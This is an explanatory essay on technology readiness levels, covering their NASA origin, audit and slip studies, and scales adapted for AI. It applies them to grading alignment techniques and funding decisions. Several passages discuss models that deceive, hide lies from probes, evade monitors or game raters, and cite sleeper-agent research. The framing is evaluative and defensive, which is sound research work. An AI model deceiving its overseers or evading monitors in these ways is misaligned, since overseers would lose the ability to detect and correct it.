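# Readiness levels and leading indicators for judging alignment research agendas

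## Readiness levels, alignment agendas and the decision to scale

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are a nine-step scale for grading how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. The scale runs from level 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real operation. NASA, the US space agency, started the scale in the 1970s, and military buyers, space agencies and research funders in the United States, Europe and Australia have since adopted it. AI alignment is a younger field whose researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check what the systems do. These researchers disagree about how to do this. A line of research with a stated route to making AI systems safer is called an agenda.

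Funders and AI laboratories cannot fully fund every alignment agenda they are considering, so they have to choose which ones to scale, meaning to give several times their present money, staff or computing power. They have to choose without the final results, which are years away, partly because researchers are preparing for AI systems that no one has built yet.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced a version of this choice in the first round of its Alignment Project, a grant programme. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The institute and its partners had £27 million available, so the average grant cannot have exceeded £450,000. Staff assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and experts then reviewed the full proposals. Those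 criteria are sensible for a first grant, but they are mostly for judging a plan and do not specify what a grantee would have to show, and by when, to deserve ten times as much money.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspected that some of the field's largest donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter relayed a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. If Chen is right about the donors, a funder who waits for clear evidence could have much less to spend by then, though another commenter thought that safety funding might matter less after an AI crash.

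### How NASA came to grade technologies

NASA held flight readiness reviews to check its spacecraft before launch. In 1969, when the agency was planning for space stations after Apollo, someone suggested holding a similar review much earlier, to judge whether the technology was ready for work on the vehicle to begin. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the readiness scale to that suggestion. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989.

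The definitions appeared in a paper by Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen on a new strategy for developing technology. Until then, NASA had developed technology mainly to meet the needs of its large missions. The new strategy made it possible to work on technologies that no mission required yet. Such speculative work was harder to prove, because a technology used in a mission is tested there, while speculative work can go untested until someone decides what to test it against. NASA had already seen promising research fail when it was handed over to mission teams. According to Héder, managers compared successful and failed transfers and found that in the successful ones, the research project had brought the technology close to flight readiness before handing it over. The levels gave researchers and mission teams a common way to describe how close a technology was. Alignment research is in much the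 same position as those speculative projects, because it is also done before the systems that will need its results exist.

In the 1989 scheme, the level a component needed before it could fly depended on the kind of component, a feature that most later users dropped. Electronic circuitry could fly after ground tests in a simulated environment, at level 5, while a propulsion system needed at least level 6 and preferably 7, then the top of the scale.

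By 1991 NASA was using nine levels, the last two of which John Mankins had added. His white paper *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), which later users copied, discusses each level, with at least one example and a rough idea of its cost.

The scale spread beyond the space programme after an audit. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which investigates government spending for the US Congress, graded the technologies in a set of weapons programmes and recommended that the Defense Department acquire nothing below level 7. The department adopted the scale. According to NASA slides (2023), its assessment guidance dates from 2003, the Energy Department's guidance from 2004 and the European Space Agency's handbook from 2008. An international standard for space systems followed in 2013. In 2011 an expert group of representatives from large industries recommended using the scale throughout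 the European Union, and by 2014 parts of Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme, were using it to set the limits of the projects they would fund.

Héder thinks the scale lost much of its substance when it moved from NASA to the EU. NASA and the Defense Department had written guidelines for assessment and used assessors from outside the development team. The EU mostly adopted the list of levels without the guidelines or the outside assessors. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, describes the scale as self-declared and warns that it may differ between sectors. Grades are of little use to funders when applicants grade themselves while competing for money.

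### The nine levels

The table gives the levels in Mankins's wording. The right-hand column applies them to the fuel cell that generated electricity on the space shuttle by combining hydrogen and oxygen. NASA uses this fuel cell to explain the two ends of the scale. The steps in between are illustrations based on Mankins's definitions, not a record of the actual programme. A "breadboard" is a rough assembly of parts that shows that something works, without regard to its final shape or size.

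| Level | Mankins's wording | What it would mean for the fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed and reported | Scientists learn that combining hydrogen and oxygen can generate electricity |
| 2 | Technology concept and/or application formulated | Someone proposes a fuel cell as a power source for spacecraft |
| 3 | Analytical and experimental critical function and/or characteristic proof-of-concept | A single cell in a laboratory delivers the current that calculations predicted |
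| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in laboratory environment | Engineers connect cells, pumps and valves on a bench, and the assembly works |
| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in relevant environment | A more realistic assembly runs in a vacuum chamber under a mission's electrical loads |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A prototype of the whole power unit works under simulated flight conditions |
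| 7 | System prototype demonstration in a space environment | A prototype at or near full size runs in orbit |
| 8 | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration | The finished unit, installed in the shuttle, passes its qualification tests |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" through successful mission operations | The fuel cell supplies electricity on shuttle missions |

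As the levels rise, the object under test comes to resemble the final product, and the test conditions come to resemble real use. The key term is "relevant environment", which NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* defines as an approximation of a specific subset of the operational environment, chosen to stress whatever is new in the technology. It can be unrealistic in many respects as long as it reproduces the conditions that could make the technology fail. For most space hardware a ground facility is enough, and the most common path to flight skips level 7. But Mankins describes a liquid-droplet radiator whose success depends on weightlessness, vacuum and temperature acting together. It can only be validated in space, so it cannot reach level 6 without a test there. An assessor therefore needs a view of how a technology might fail before grading it.

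A readiness level is a record of performance so far. It contains no estimate of how hard the next step will be. Of two technologies at level 4, one may be a year from use and the other stuck there for good. Jet-engine chevrons, the saw-toothed nozzle edges that make airliners quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, and a NASA project manager called that rise "almost meteoric". Héder makes the point about odds with some arithmetic. Getting from level 1 to level 9 takes eight steps. If a fraction *d* of projects drops out at each step, the share that arrives is (1 − *d*)⁸. With a drop-out rate of 5% per step, 66% of projects reach the top; with 20%, only 17% do. The rates are invented, but they show how much depends on a number that the scale does not supply. (Whether low grades have in practice foretold delay and overspending is a separate, empirical question.)

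Mankins expected level 4 to cost several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4, with costs typically peaking at level 8. Quick, cheap progress through the first three levels therefore gives funders only weak evidence about what the remaining levels will cost.

The scale also doesn't measure whether the goal is worth reaching. A level 9 technology works in its operational environment, but there may be no demand for it. Australia created a separate Commercial Readiness Index for renewable energy because technical maturity had not guaranteed a place in the market.

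Grades also go out of date. If an engineer proposed a major improvement to the shuttle's fuel cell, NASA would put the new idea at level 1 and leave the old design at 9. Grading is harder when the technology stays the same but the world around it changes. Héder's example is SHA-1, a cryptographic function that software used to detect tampering. When it was new, finding two inputs that produced the same output was practically impossible. By 2015, it could be done with about $100,000 of rented computing power. Héder concludes that a level for an information technology means almost nothing unless it comes with an environment and a date. The same must hold for alignment techniques, so a grade based on this year's models applies only to those models.

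### The agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a yearly series and gives a good idea of how crowded the field is. Its compilers sorted about 800 links, mostly papers and blog posts, into roughly 70 agendas. The 2024 edition had about 300 links and the 2023 edition about 200, although some of the increase comes from a more thorough search. The compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. They define an agenda loosely, as work that shares similar methods, similar aims or just a circle of people who work together. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they mostly catch work that has already turned into papers, so the review is more useful for seeing the range of work than for counting all of it. Five families of agendas matter most here.

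*Training from human preferences* is the most established agenda. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. Arb Research files it under "iterative alignment", a category with more than 500 full-time staff across the industry. The argument that this training makes models safe rests on some hopeful assumptions, including that models will not readily learn to deceive.

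*Interpretability* researchers explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Some, an estimated 100 to 200 people, are trying to reverse-engineer the full computation. Others build simpler tools that detect or alter one specific thing.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge on their own. In debate, AI systems argue against each other, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

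*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. The best-known version in alignment, Guaranteed-Safe AI, would have AI systems produce code or control policies with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a specification, given a model of the world. The staff estimate is 10 to 100 people, but these figures are rough.

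*Theoretical work* has no product to test. Researchers in agent foundations look for the mathematics of goal-directed systems. Those working on heuristic explanations try to formalise what it means to explain a neural network's behaviour, so that they can predict rare and extreme outputs without sampling them. These groups are tiny. Three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned.

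The number of researchers working on an agenda is a poor guide to its merit, since much of the work on preferences also makes chatbots pleasant to use and AI companies would pay for it anyway. Readiness levels seem fairer, but ranking agendas purely by maturity would tend to favour those that picked an easier problem. Arb Research labels many agendas by the difficulty of the version of the alignment problem they address. It labels steering a model by altering its internal activity "average", and debate, Guaranteed-Safe AI and heuristic explanations "worst-case", where researchers must assume that a model may seek power and deceive them from the start. It also makes little sense to grade a whole agenda, because researchers can test only the specific techniques it has produced, and these may be at different readiness levels.

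### Level, indicator and milestone

To use any of this, a funder needs to distinguish three ideas. Suppose an interpretability team has built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying.

The probe's *readiness level* describes its current state. The team has tested the probe in the laboratory on a model they had trained to lie, and it caught most of the lies, which perhaps puts it at level 4.

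A *leading indicator* is something observable early that changes the probability of later success. The team now runs the probe on three models of increasing size, and its accuracy falls with each increase. The probe's readiness level stays the same because its earlier results still hold. But it now seems less likely to work on the largest models, and a funder who looked only at the readiness level would miss this.

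A *milestone* is a commitment to achieve a result, with the deadline and pass mark fixed before the work starts. For example, a team might commit to building a probe that, by 30 June, catches 90% of the lies told by a model the team has never seen, with no more than one false alarm per hundred honest answers. If the team instead ran fifty experiments and announced the best one in June, the score might be just as high, but the funder would not know how many of the other experiments had failed.

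## How well readiness levels have predicted delay and cost

A readiness level records past tests, but buyers often treat it as a forecast. When a defence ministry refuses to build a weapon around a level 4 technology, it is predicting that the weapon would arrive late and over budget. The evidence for such predictions comes mostly from small samples of weapons and space programmes, and almost all of it concerns delay and cost rather than whether the technology eventually worked.

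### The 1999 audit

*Best Practices* (1999), the General Accounting Office (GAO) audit that brought the scale into the US Defense Department, covered 23 technologies. Nineteen came from five weapons programmes, three from Ford and one from the satellite maker Hughes. The auditors asked each technology's managers what readiness level it had reached when it entered a product or weapons programme, and the answers ranged from 2 to 9.

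Programmes whose key technologies started at levels 6 to 8 met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to. Programmes that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had large overruns. The Army's Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition started with one key technology at level 2 and four at level 3. Its costs grew by 88% and its schedule slipped by 62%. The Comanche helicopter, with technologies at levels 3 and 5, exceeded its planned cost by 101% and its schedule by 120%. Ford's new Jaguar and Hughes's HS-702 satellite, with technologies at levels 8 and 6 respectively, had no overruns.

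The contrast is large, but the study was not designed to isolate the effect of readiness. Managers graded their technologies in retrospect, and a manager whose programme had gone badly had some reason to remember the technology as immature. GAO chose firms known for developing advanced products quickly, and weapons programmes both with and without problems. It could give cost and schedule results for only four products. Both successes were commercial and both failures were Army programmes, so Ford may simply have been better than the Army at developing products. GAO also attributed part of Comanche's overrun to changes in its scope, funding and pace.

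A comparison of four technologies within the Comanche programme is more convincing, because all four had the same customer and went through the same budget changes. The rotor and engine started at level 5, had fewer problems and added little to the overrun. The integrated avionics and the infrared night-vision system started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5. But the comparison still covers only four technologies.

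The successes also took longer than they appear to have. Ford had worked on the Jaguar's voice controls for over ten years before putting them into a car, and Hughes put off its satellite for a similar time while the solar cells matured. These years don't count as delay, because delay is measured from the start of product development. GAO argues for waiting because it saves money. A small laboratory team costs much less to keep going while it solves a problem than a full engineering workforce does. Industry experts estimated that fixing a problem before product development brings a tenfold saving compared with fixing it afterwards. This gives funders of alignment research a reason to keep a team small until its technique works, but no reason to expect the technique any sooner.

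### The curve from 28 NASA programmes

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, tried to put a number on the delay. They took 28 NASA programmes and compared how long each was supposed to take with how long it took. The slip is the difference divided by the original estimate, so a four-year project that takes six years has slipped by 50%. They grouped the programmes by readiness level at the start, averaged the slips in each group and fitted a curve to the averages:

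mean slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

For a programme starting at level 6, the exponent is −3.36, so the mean slip is 8.29 × e^(−3.36), or about 29%. Each extra level cuts the mean slip by 43%. A second curve, 20.47 × e^(−0.57 × TRL), was fitted to the worst slip at each level and gives the last column of the table.

| Starting level | Observed mean slip | Mean slip from the curve | Worst slip from the curve |
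|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

Dubos and his co-authors wanted managers to use these results to set safety margins. By their calculation, a programme starting at level 6 should add 43% to its schedule to reduce the risk of overshooting it to 20%. To get that figure, they assumed that slips follow a normal distribution, which they could not check with about six programmes per level.

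The curve is no help with early-stage research, including alignment theory that has no prototype, because none of the 28 programmes started below level 4. Extending the curve to level 2 gives a slip of about 270%, which would turn a five-year plan into one of more than eighteen years, but no data support that figure.

Slip also varied a lot around these averages. At every level, including 4 and 5, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. This surprised Dubos and colleagues, who guessed that these programmes had built generous margins into their original estimates. If so, slip partly reflects how cautious the original estimate was, and a team can reduce it by promising a later finish date.

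The paper reports that its main curve accounts for 94% of the variation in the outcome (an R² of 0.94). But the curve was fitted to five averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between programmes that make forecasting hard.

In *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (2011), Edmund Conrow, a specialist in risk management, re-examined the same 28 programmes and disputed several of the claims Dubos and his co-authors made about schedule risk. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) collects figures from his objections that weaken those claims. Conrow's own regression of schedule change on the NASA data had an R² of 0.26. When he repeated the original paper's calculations and adjusted for the small number of data points, he got R² values of 0.52 and 0.02. Dubos and his co-authors do not appear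 to have published a reply.

Both sides can be right, because average slip fell as the starting level rose, but the level was still a poor guide to any one programme. The pattern could help a funder plan a budget for fifty projects much more than it could help one decide whether to scale a single project.

### Other samples, and one very slow aircraft

A larger study had similar results to GAO's. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites an analysis of 62 Defense Department programmes. Those that had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. The rest averaged 32% growth in development cost and a 20-month delay. Waiting for level 7 might not have prevented these overruns, since programmes that use proven technology are probably less ambitious. Designs also have to mature, not just technology. *The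 Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) links more mature designs to less cost growth and less delay.

El-Khoury and Kenley thought that data on 19 NASA aeronautical technologies strongly supported GAO's advice. The standard deviation of the remaining development time was more than ten years at each level up to 5, but 5.6 years at level 6, which suggests that a project becomes far more predictable once it reaches level 6.

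Nearly all of that drop comes from a single technology, the tiltrotor used in the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation recalculated from the published figures is about 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 years at level 6.

The same data also show whether early speed predicts later speed, which is more useful to research funders. Technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next, with a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between the time from level 2 to 3 and the time from level 3 to 4. But the times for the steps after level 6 had almost no relation to the early ones. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this is because a technology passes around then from researchers to the people who build the operational system. The correlations are uncertain because there were so few technologies,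 but they don't support the idea that technologies that progress quickly in the laboratory will also be finished quickly.

A worse problem for anyone choosing between agendas is that the sample includes only technologies that reached level 6 or level 9, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a project will be abandoned. El-Khoury and Kenley also had a much larger set of 582 Army technologies, but its dates were projections from briefings rather than records of what happened.

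### Fast-track weapons in 2026

The Defense Department agreed with GAO's 1999 recommendations but still often starts programmes with immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) looked at a fast-track route meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies (level 6 or lower), and some were at level 3 or 4. Of eight such programmes still on the route, seven still have immature technologies.

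GAO contrasts them with the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were at level 7 or higher and which reached full-rate production within five years. This comparison makes the scale look slightly more predictive than it is, because the F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber, by contrast, now expects to take 14 years from entering the fast track to providing an initial capability.

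Another 11 programmes started without naming any critical technologies, so there was nothing to grade. One was the XM30, an Army combat vehicle. The Army named its critical technologies only this year, seven years after the programme joined the route, and rated several of them immature. GAO recommended that programmes on the route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. The department agreed, as it had with similar advice 27 years earlier.

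### Why levels should not be averaged

Some of the trouble in these studies comes from doing arithmetic on readiness levels, which are ordinal. Level 6 is higher than level 5, but nobody has defined how much higher, so there is no sound basis for averaging them. Yet Dubos and colleagues gave each NASA programme a single level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down, so that 4.62 became 4. A low-cost part that could disable the whole spacecraft hardly affects such an average.

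In a second paper, *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* (2011), Conrow tried to estimate the distances between levels. Experts compared the levels in pairs, and he turned their judgements into a new scale, which roughly follows the formula 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³. On this scale, level 3 is 0.67, level 6 is 2.94 and level 9 is 9.09. For a system with one component at level 3 and another at level 9, the ordinary average is 6. The average on Conrow's scale is 4.88, which corresponds to an ordinary level of about 7.2.

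So the same system is either below or above GAO's threshold of 7, depending on how far apart one thinks the levels are. Conrow's spacing isn't obviously right either. El-Khoury and Kenley ask what an expert could mean by saying that level 9 is 2.5 times as mature as level 6, and would rather have experts compare something definite, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

The usual alternative is to give a system the level of its least mature part. This avoids the arithmetic but can cause needless alarm. An engineering manager at BP told Olechowski and colleagues about a blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency. Its new valves were at level 3 because they had not been tested under the sea, so the whole device was rated level 3. "Management gets a minor stroke," he said, although a pressure-chamber test could have moved the valves to level 5 with little effort.

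Readiness levels still work well as dated milestones. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) combined milestone data from earlier programmes with random simulation to forecast schedules for US nuclear weapons programmes. A method like this can give a range of finishing dates without treating the levels as quantities.

### Integration and inflated grades

Assessors usually grade components one at a time, but many failures happen where components meet. Olechowski and colleagues interviewed people at seven organisations that use the scale, including NASA, BP, Google and John Deere, and identified 15 problems, including integration. One BP manager with 18 years in the industry traced many of the big mistakes he had seen to poor management of the interfaces between components. Researchers have proposed a "system readiness level" that combines the grades of components with grades for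 their connections. A team at John Deere tried it and gave up because the mathematics did not work.

The James Webb Space Telescope shows that a project can run late and over budget even when its component technologies have high readiness levels. All its enabling technologies had reached level 6 by February 2007, more than a year before the preliminary design review. A SpaceNews article put the estimated cost at $3.6 billion and credited NASA's management with keeping to budget and schedule. The telescope did not launch until December 2021, and it cost more than twice that estimate.

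Grades can also be too high when something depends on them. Developers often grade their own technology because they know it best, but they may be optimistic, competing for money or trying to avoid scrutiny. A John Deere manager said that whoever favours a technology will inevitably rate its level higher than everyone else does. Funders make this worse when they use levels to decide eligibility, as Horizon 2020 did. The interviews suggest that the bias is real but don't show how large it is. In GAO's 1999 study, by contrast, managers may have graded failed technologies too low.

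Honest assessors disagree too, because the definitions depend on words such as "validation" and "demonstration". At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one reviewer might ask for a physical test where another would accept a simulation. The engineering company Alstom had at least three versions of the scale in different divisions. Bakke and Haskins (2018) found similar variety in their literature review, and Héder saw the definitions loosen in the same way when the scale moved to the EU. A funder who receives two proposals at "level 5" therefore can't assume the teams have done comparable tests.

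### Rating the difficulty of the next step

A readiness level does not include an estimate of how hard the next step will be, so in 1998 Mankins proposed a second scale for this, the research and development degree of difficulty (R&D³). It has five levels. At the first, Mankins put the chance that a normal research effort would succeed at 99%. At the fifth, where success would require a fundamental scientific breakthrough, he put the chance at 20%.

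James Bilbro's advancement degree of difficulty (AD²), from 2007, is a nine-step scale with a similar purpose. It runs from technology that already exists and needs little or no change to work that lies outside anyone's experience and has no workable approach in sight. Assessors consider what it would take to move a component from its present readiness level to the one it needs, including the cost and time.

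These scales cover what the readiness level leaves out, but they are also easy to misuse. Mankins himself later proposed an index that multiplies, for each technology, the number of levels still to climb by the degree of difficulty and by a score for how much the mission needs the technology, then averages the results. The number of levels still to climb is a difference between ordinal grades, so the index has the same flaw as the NASA averages.

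Few of the organisations in the interviews had a method for judging the next step. BP sorted more than 500 components on one project by readiness level and by low, medium or high difficulty. Alstom estimated each key technology's chance of technical success, using the readiness level as one input, and plotted it against the expected reward. NASA wanted a standard process but had none. In *Part 2*, Klessova and Engell use 38 development processes to try to give predictions of effort a better basis. They stress that projects move up the scale in different ways, with some integrating new components early and others late, and with varying amounts of testing at each stage.

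A difficulty rating is also weaker evidence than a readiness level. An outsider can check a readiness level against test records, but a difficulty rating is a forecast, usually by people close to the work. Dubos and colleagues compared readiness levels with later results, but there seems to be no published study that does the same for difficulty ratings. Still, a difficulty rating would have helped with BP's blowout preventer, since managers would have learned from a grade of "level 3, low difficulty" that they needed a pressure chamber and not a new design.

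## Assigning a readiness level to an alignment technique

BP could have used a pressure chamber to move its valves from level 3 to level 5 because engineers know how the deep sea affects a valve. AI developers have no equivalent test. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI system can reach level 7, a prototype working in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike those it learned from. For example, a target-recognition system might work in clear weather but fail in fog, and a single field demonstration could easily miss that. Several groups have therefore rewritten the scale for AI. They designed their versions for AI products, but most of their changes also apply to alignment techniques.

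### Scales already adapted to AI

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) keeps the nine levels, adds a level 0 for pure theory and attaches a review to every level. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team. Fellow researchers check the first experiments at level 1, engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the system. This partly stops developers from grading their own work, but only from the middle of the scale upwards.

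Lavin and colleagues also plan for projects to move back down the scale. At level 2, for example, part of the work often goes on to a prototype while the rest returns to basic research. At level 9, a team that changes any component of a deployed system must take the system back to level 7 or lower and test the integration again. AI companies replace their models often, so under this rule an alignment technique would rarely stay at level 9 for long.

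In their scheme, a system has the same level as its lowest-level part, and each technology has a card that records its data, assumptions and known weaknesses. Their sample card is for a program that helps pathologists find cancer in brain tissue. It lists the program at level 4, with an accuracy above 97% on the five main brain cancers. It also includes a warning that the whole model would need retraining if the source of the images changed, which would matter more than the level to a hospital with a different scanner.

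Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a study for the European Commission, kept the nine levels but argued that a level means nothing until someone specifies how broad the task is. Robot vacuum cleaners are at level 9 if the task is to vacuum a floor, but at a much lower level if they also have to pick up objects, put them back and clean vertical surfaces with people and pets around. The researchers also rated expert systems, programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge, at level 9 for narrow, fixed bodies of knowledge but at a very low level for common sense.

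Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plot the readiness level against the breadth of the task. A steeply falling line suggests that the broader task needs new fundamental research. A flat line at middling levels may mean that the obstacles are things like safety or ease of use. Many of the study's grades are now out of date, but the method still works. For an alignment technique, breadth means the range of models and kinds of work it has to cover. A lie detector for one model answering trivia questions is a different technology from one for any model doing any job.

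Browne and Bailey, who write about narrow military systems, add five thresholds that a system must clear before deployment: alignment, justified confidence (test results good enough to warrant trust), governance, data readiness and human readiness. To check alignment, testers put the system through many scenarios and fail it if it ever does something forbidden, such as attacking inside a no-strike zone. Browne and Bailey concede that complete assurance is arguably impossible.

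*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) proposes the thresholds and applies them to hypothetical systems with high readiness levels, which often fall short. These examples show how the method works but are not evidence about real products. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) reports that a commercially mature product at TRL 9 can rate as low as 1 under these thresholds.

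RAIL itself, published in August 2026, is a program in which several language models grade a written description of an AI project. One model gives an evidence grade from 1 to 9, based on the most realistic conditions in which the project has worked. Six others each look for one kind of gap, such as poor data or a vague specification, and can cap the level at 6 or 4. Ordinary code then takes the lowest number:

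level = min(evidence grade, six caps, certification cap)

The certification cap is 7 for an uncertified project in a regulated field. Otherwise it is 9, which has no effect. A final model can lower the result but not raise it. One graduate thesis described an image-analysis program that ran on a public cloud server. The program's evidence grade was 7, but one cap was 4, so its level was 4.

Vasquez and colleagues compared RAIL with a single language model that followed the *AI Watch* version of the scale. Across ten theses, the single model gave an average level of 6.2, while RAIL gave 4.5. The single model rated one thesis at level 7 because the algorithm in that thesis had reconstructed one real object with a real camera. The experiment had no expert grades for comparison, so it shows that RAIL is stricter but not that it is more accurate.

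Taking the minimum is a good rule for alignment techniques too, since an impressive experiment then can't make up for a serious gap. RAIL imposes a cap only if the description mentions a gap, because single models tended to report gaps that the text gave no sign of. Using that condition for alignment techniques would be a mistake, because a team that had never tested its monitor against a model trying to evade it could avoid the cap by not mentioning it. Funders should instead assume that a team has not run any test it doesn't report.

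### What the technique is for

*AGI Safety*, part of an online textbook, puts most proposed alignment solutions at very low readiness levels but doesn't grade them individually. To grade a technique, an assessor first has to write down what it does, which models it must work on, and whether those models may be trying to defeat it.

The function must be specific enough that a test could show the technique fails to perform it. "Flags false statements when the model has the information to know better" is specific enough, but "makes models safer" is too vague. The description of the class of models should include their size, how developers trained them and the work they will be doing. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give each technology the level that the best team has reached because, they argue, others quickly copy digital technology. That suits a funder surveying a whole field, but a funder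 considering a particular team should grade that team's version.

A model might try to defeat an alignment technique, a problem engineers rarely face with other technologies. For example, a probe may detect lying that results from a quirk in a model's training but miss it in a model that has learned to hide its lies.

How much opposition to expect depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, and researchers disagree widely about that. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, an essay that expands on a suggestion by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, lays out the possibilities according to which technique would be enough for very powerful AI:

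| Difficulty | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training from human preferences |
| 3 | The same, with AI feedback to cover unusual cases |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, at level 5 with AI systems helping to improve it |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability tools |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
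| 8 | Theory worked out in advance |
| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing |

The most important boundary comes after level 3. Beyond it, the essay assumes that a model which understands its situation and earns perfect ratings has probably learned what its raters like to see, not the goal they had in mind, so good behaviour in tests is no longer enough.

This difficulty scale is easy to confuse with readiness levels, but it rates the problem, not the technique, and nobody knows which level is correct. Preference training could be at readiness level 9 and still be enough only if the difficulty is 2 or below. The essay warns that an inadequate technique will make a system look aligned for a while, so a mature technique can hide the problem it fails to solve. Since funders don't know the difficulty, they should grade each technique at least twice, once for an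 easy case and once for a hard one.

### Environments and evidence

The written statement determines the operational environment. For a monitor on a coding assistant, it is the assistant's work for real customers. The relevant environment is harder to define because the sources differ on how harsh it should be. NASA calls for conditions that stress the technology, while the *AI Watch* study requires only typical ones at level 5.

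NASA's approach is better here. If a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time on a typical day's traffic. Harder tests for a monitor might include much longer tasks, unfamiliar subjects and a model that has read about how the monitor works.

When assigning a level, Vasquez and colleagues give no credit for plans, choose the lower level when the evidence falls between two, and don't assume a project is as mature as a component it borrows. All three rules suit alignment research.

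A technique's readiness level is that of its least ready essential part. A monitor, for example, needs a probe, a threshold for raising the alarm and someone who acts on the alarm. If the probe has done well in demanding tests but nobody has checked whether staff respond in time, the monitor gets the level of the staff response. Assessors should record which part set the level and what test would raise it, so that managers don't panic as BP's did. Assessors should also come from outside the team, because developers often overrate their own technology.

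The table below adapts Mankins's levels to alignment techniques and borrows a little from Lavin and colleagues. It is new, and no funder has tried it yet. The right-hand column applies each level to a probe that flags a model's lies.

| Level | What the evidence must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported a principle that a technique could use | A model's internal activity differs between true and false statements |
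| 2 | Someone has specified the technique, the models it is for and the ways it could fail | A team proposes a probe for chatbots and lists how a model might evade it |
| 3 | The central mechanism beats a baseline in a simple experiment | On a small model, the probe beats guessing from the text alone |
| 4 | All the essential parts work together in the laboratory | The probe, threshold and reviewer together catch a model that the team trained to lie |
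| 5 | The parts still work under conditions chosen to make them fail | They catch a larger model that the team trained to evade the probe |
| 6 | The complete technique works under those conditions when outsiders run the test | Another team plants lies without telling the developers where |
| 7 | The technique works in a trial on a model in real use, and there is another way to find what it missed | A company runs the probe on live conversations and investigates a sample of those it passed |
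| 8 | The finished technique passes fixed tests for a named class of models | The probe meets its pass marks on every model in the class |
| 9 | The technique keeps working in sustained use, and assessors grade it again when the models change | After a year, investigators have found few lies that the probe missed |

Level 5 requires an opponent only if the models may be trying to defeat the technique. The second check at level 7 has no counterpart in Mankins's scale. A fuel cell's failure in orbit is obvious because the power goes out, but a monitor that misses every lie looks the same as one that has no lies to catch, so the developers need another way to tell them apart.

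### Three techniques, graded twice

The grades in this part are rough judgements based on the table, and another assessor might well move any of them by a level. The first grade is for today's models doing work that people can check. The second is for models whose work people cannot judge and that may be trying to defeat the technique. The two cases already overlap, because people struggle to check some of what today's models produce.

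The function of *preference training* here is to make a model follow ordinary instructions and refuse plainly harmful requests. It is at level 9 for today's models. Developers have used it in popular chatbots for years, and people can usually see when it fails by reading the answer. It still fails, but level 9 doesn't require perfection.

For the second class of models, the grade falls to about 2. Preference training depends on people being able to tell better answers from worse ones, which they can't do for these models. Deception would be a further problem. *AGI Safety* cites Hubinger and colleagues' work on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to deceive, as evidence that this sort of training does not remove deception once a model has learned it.

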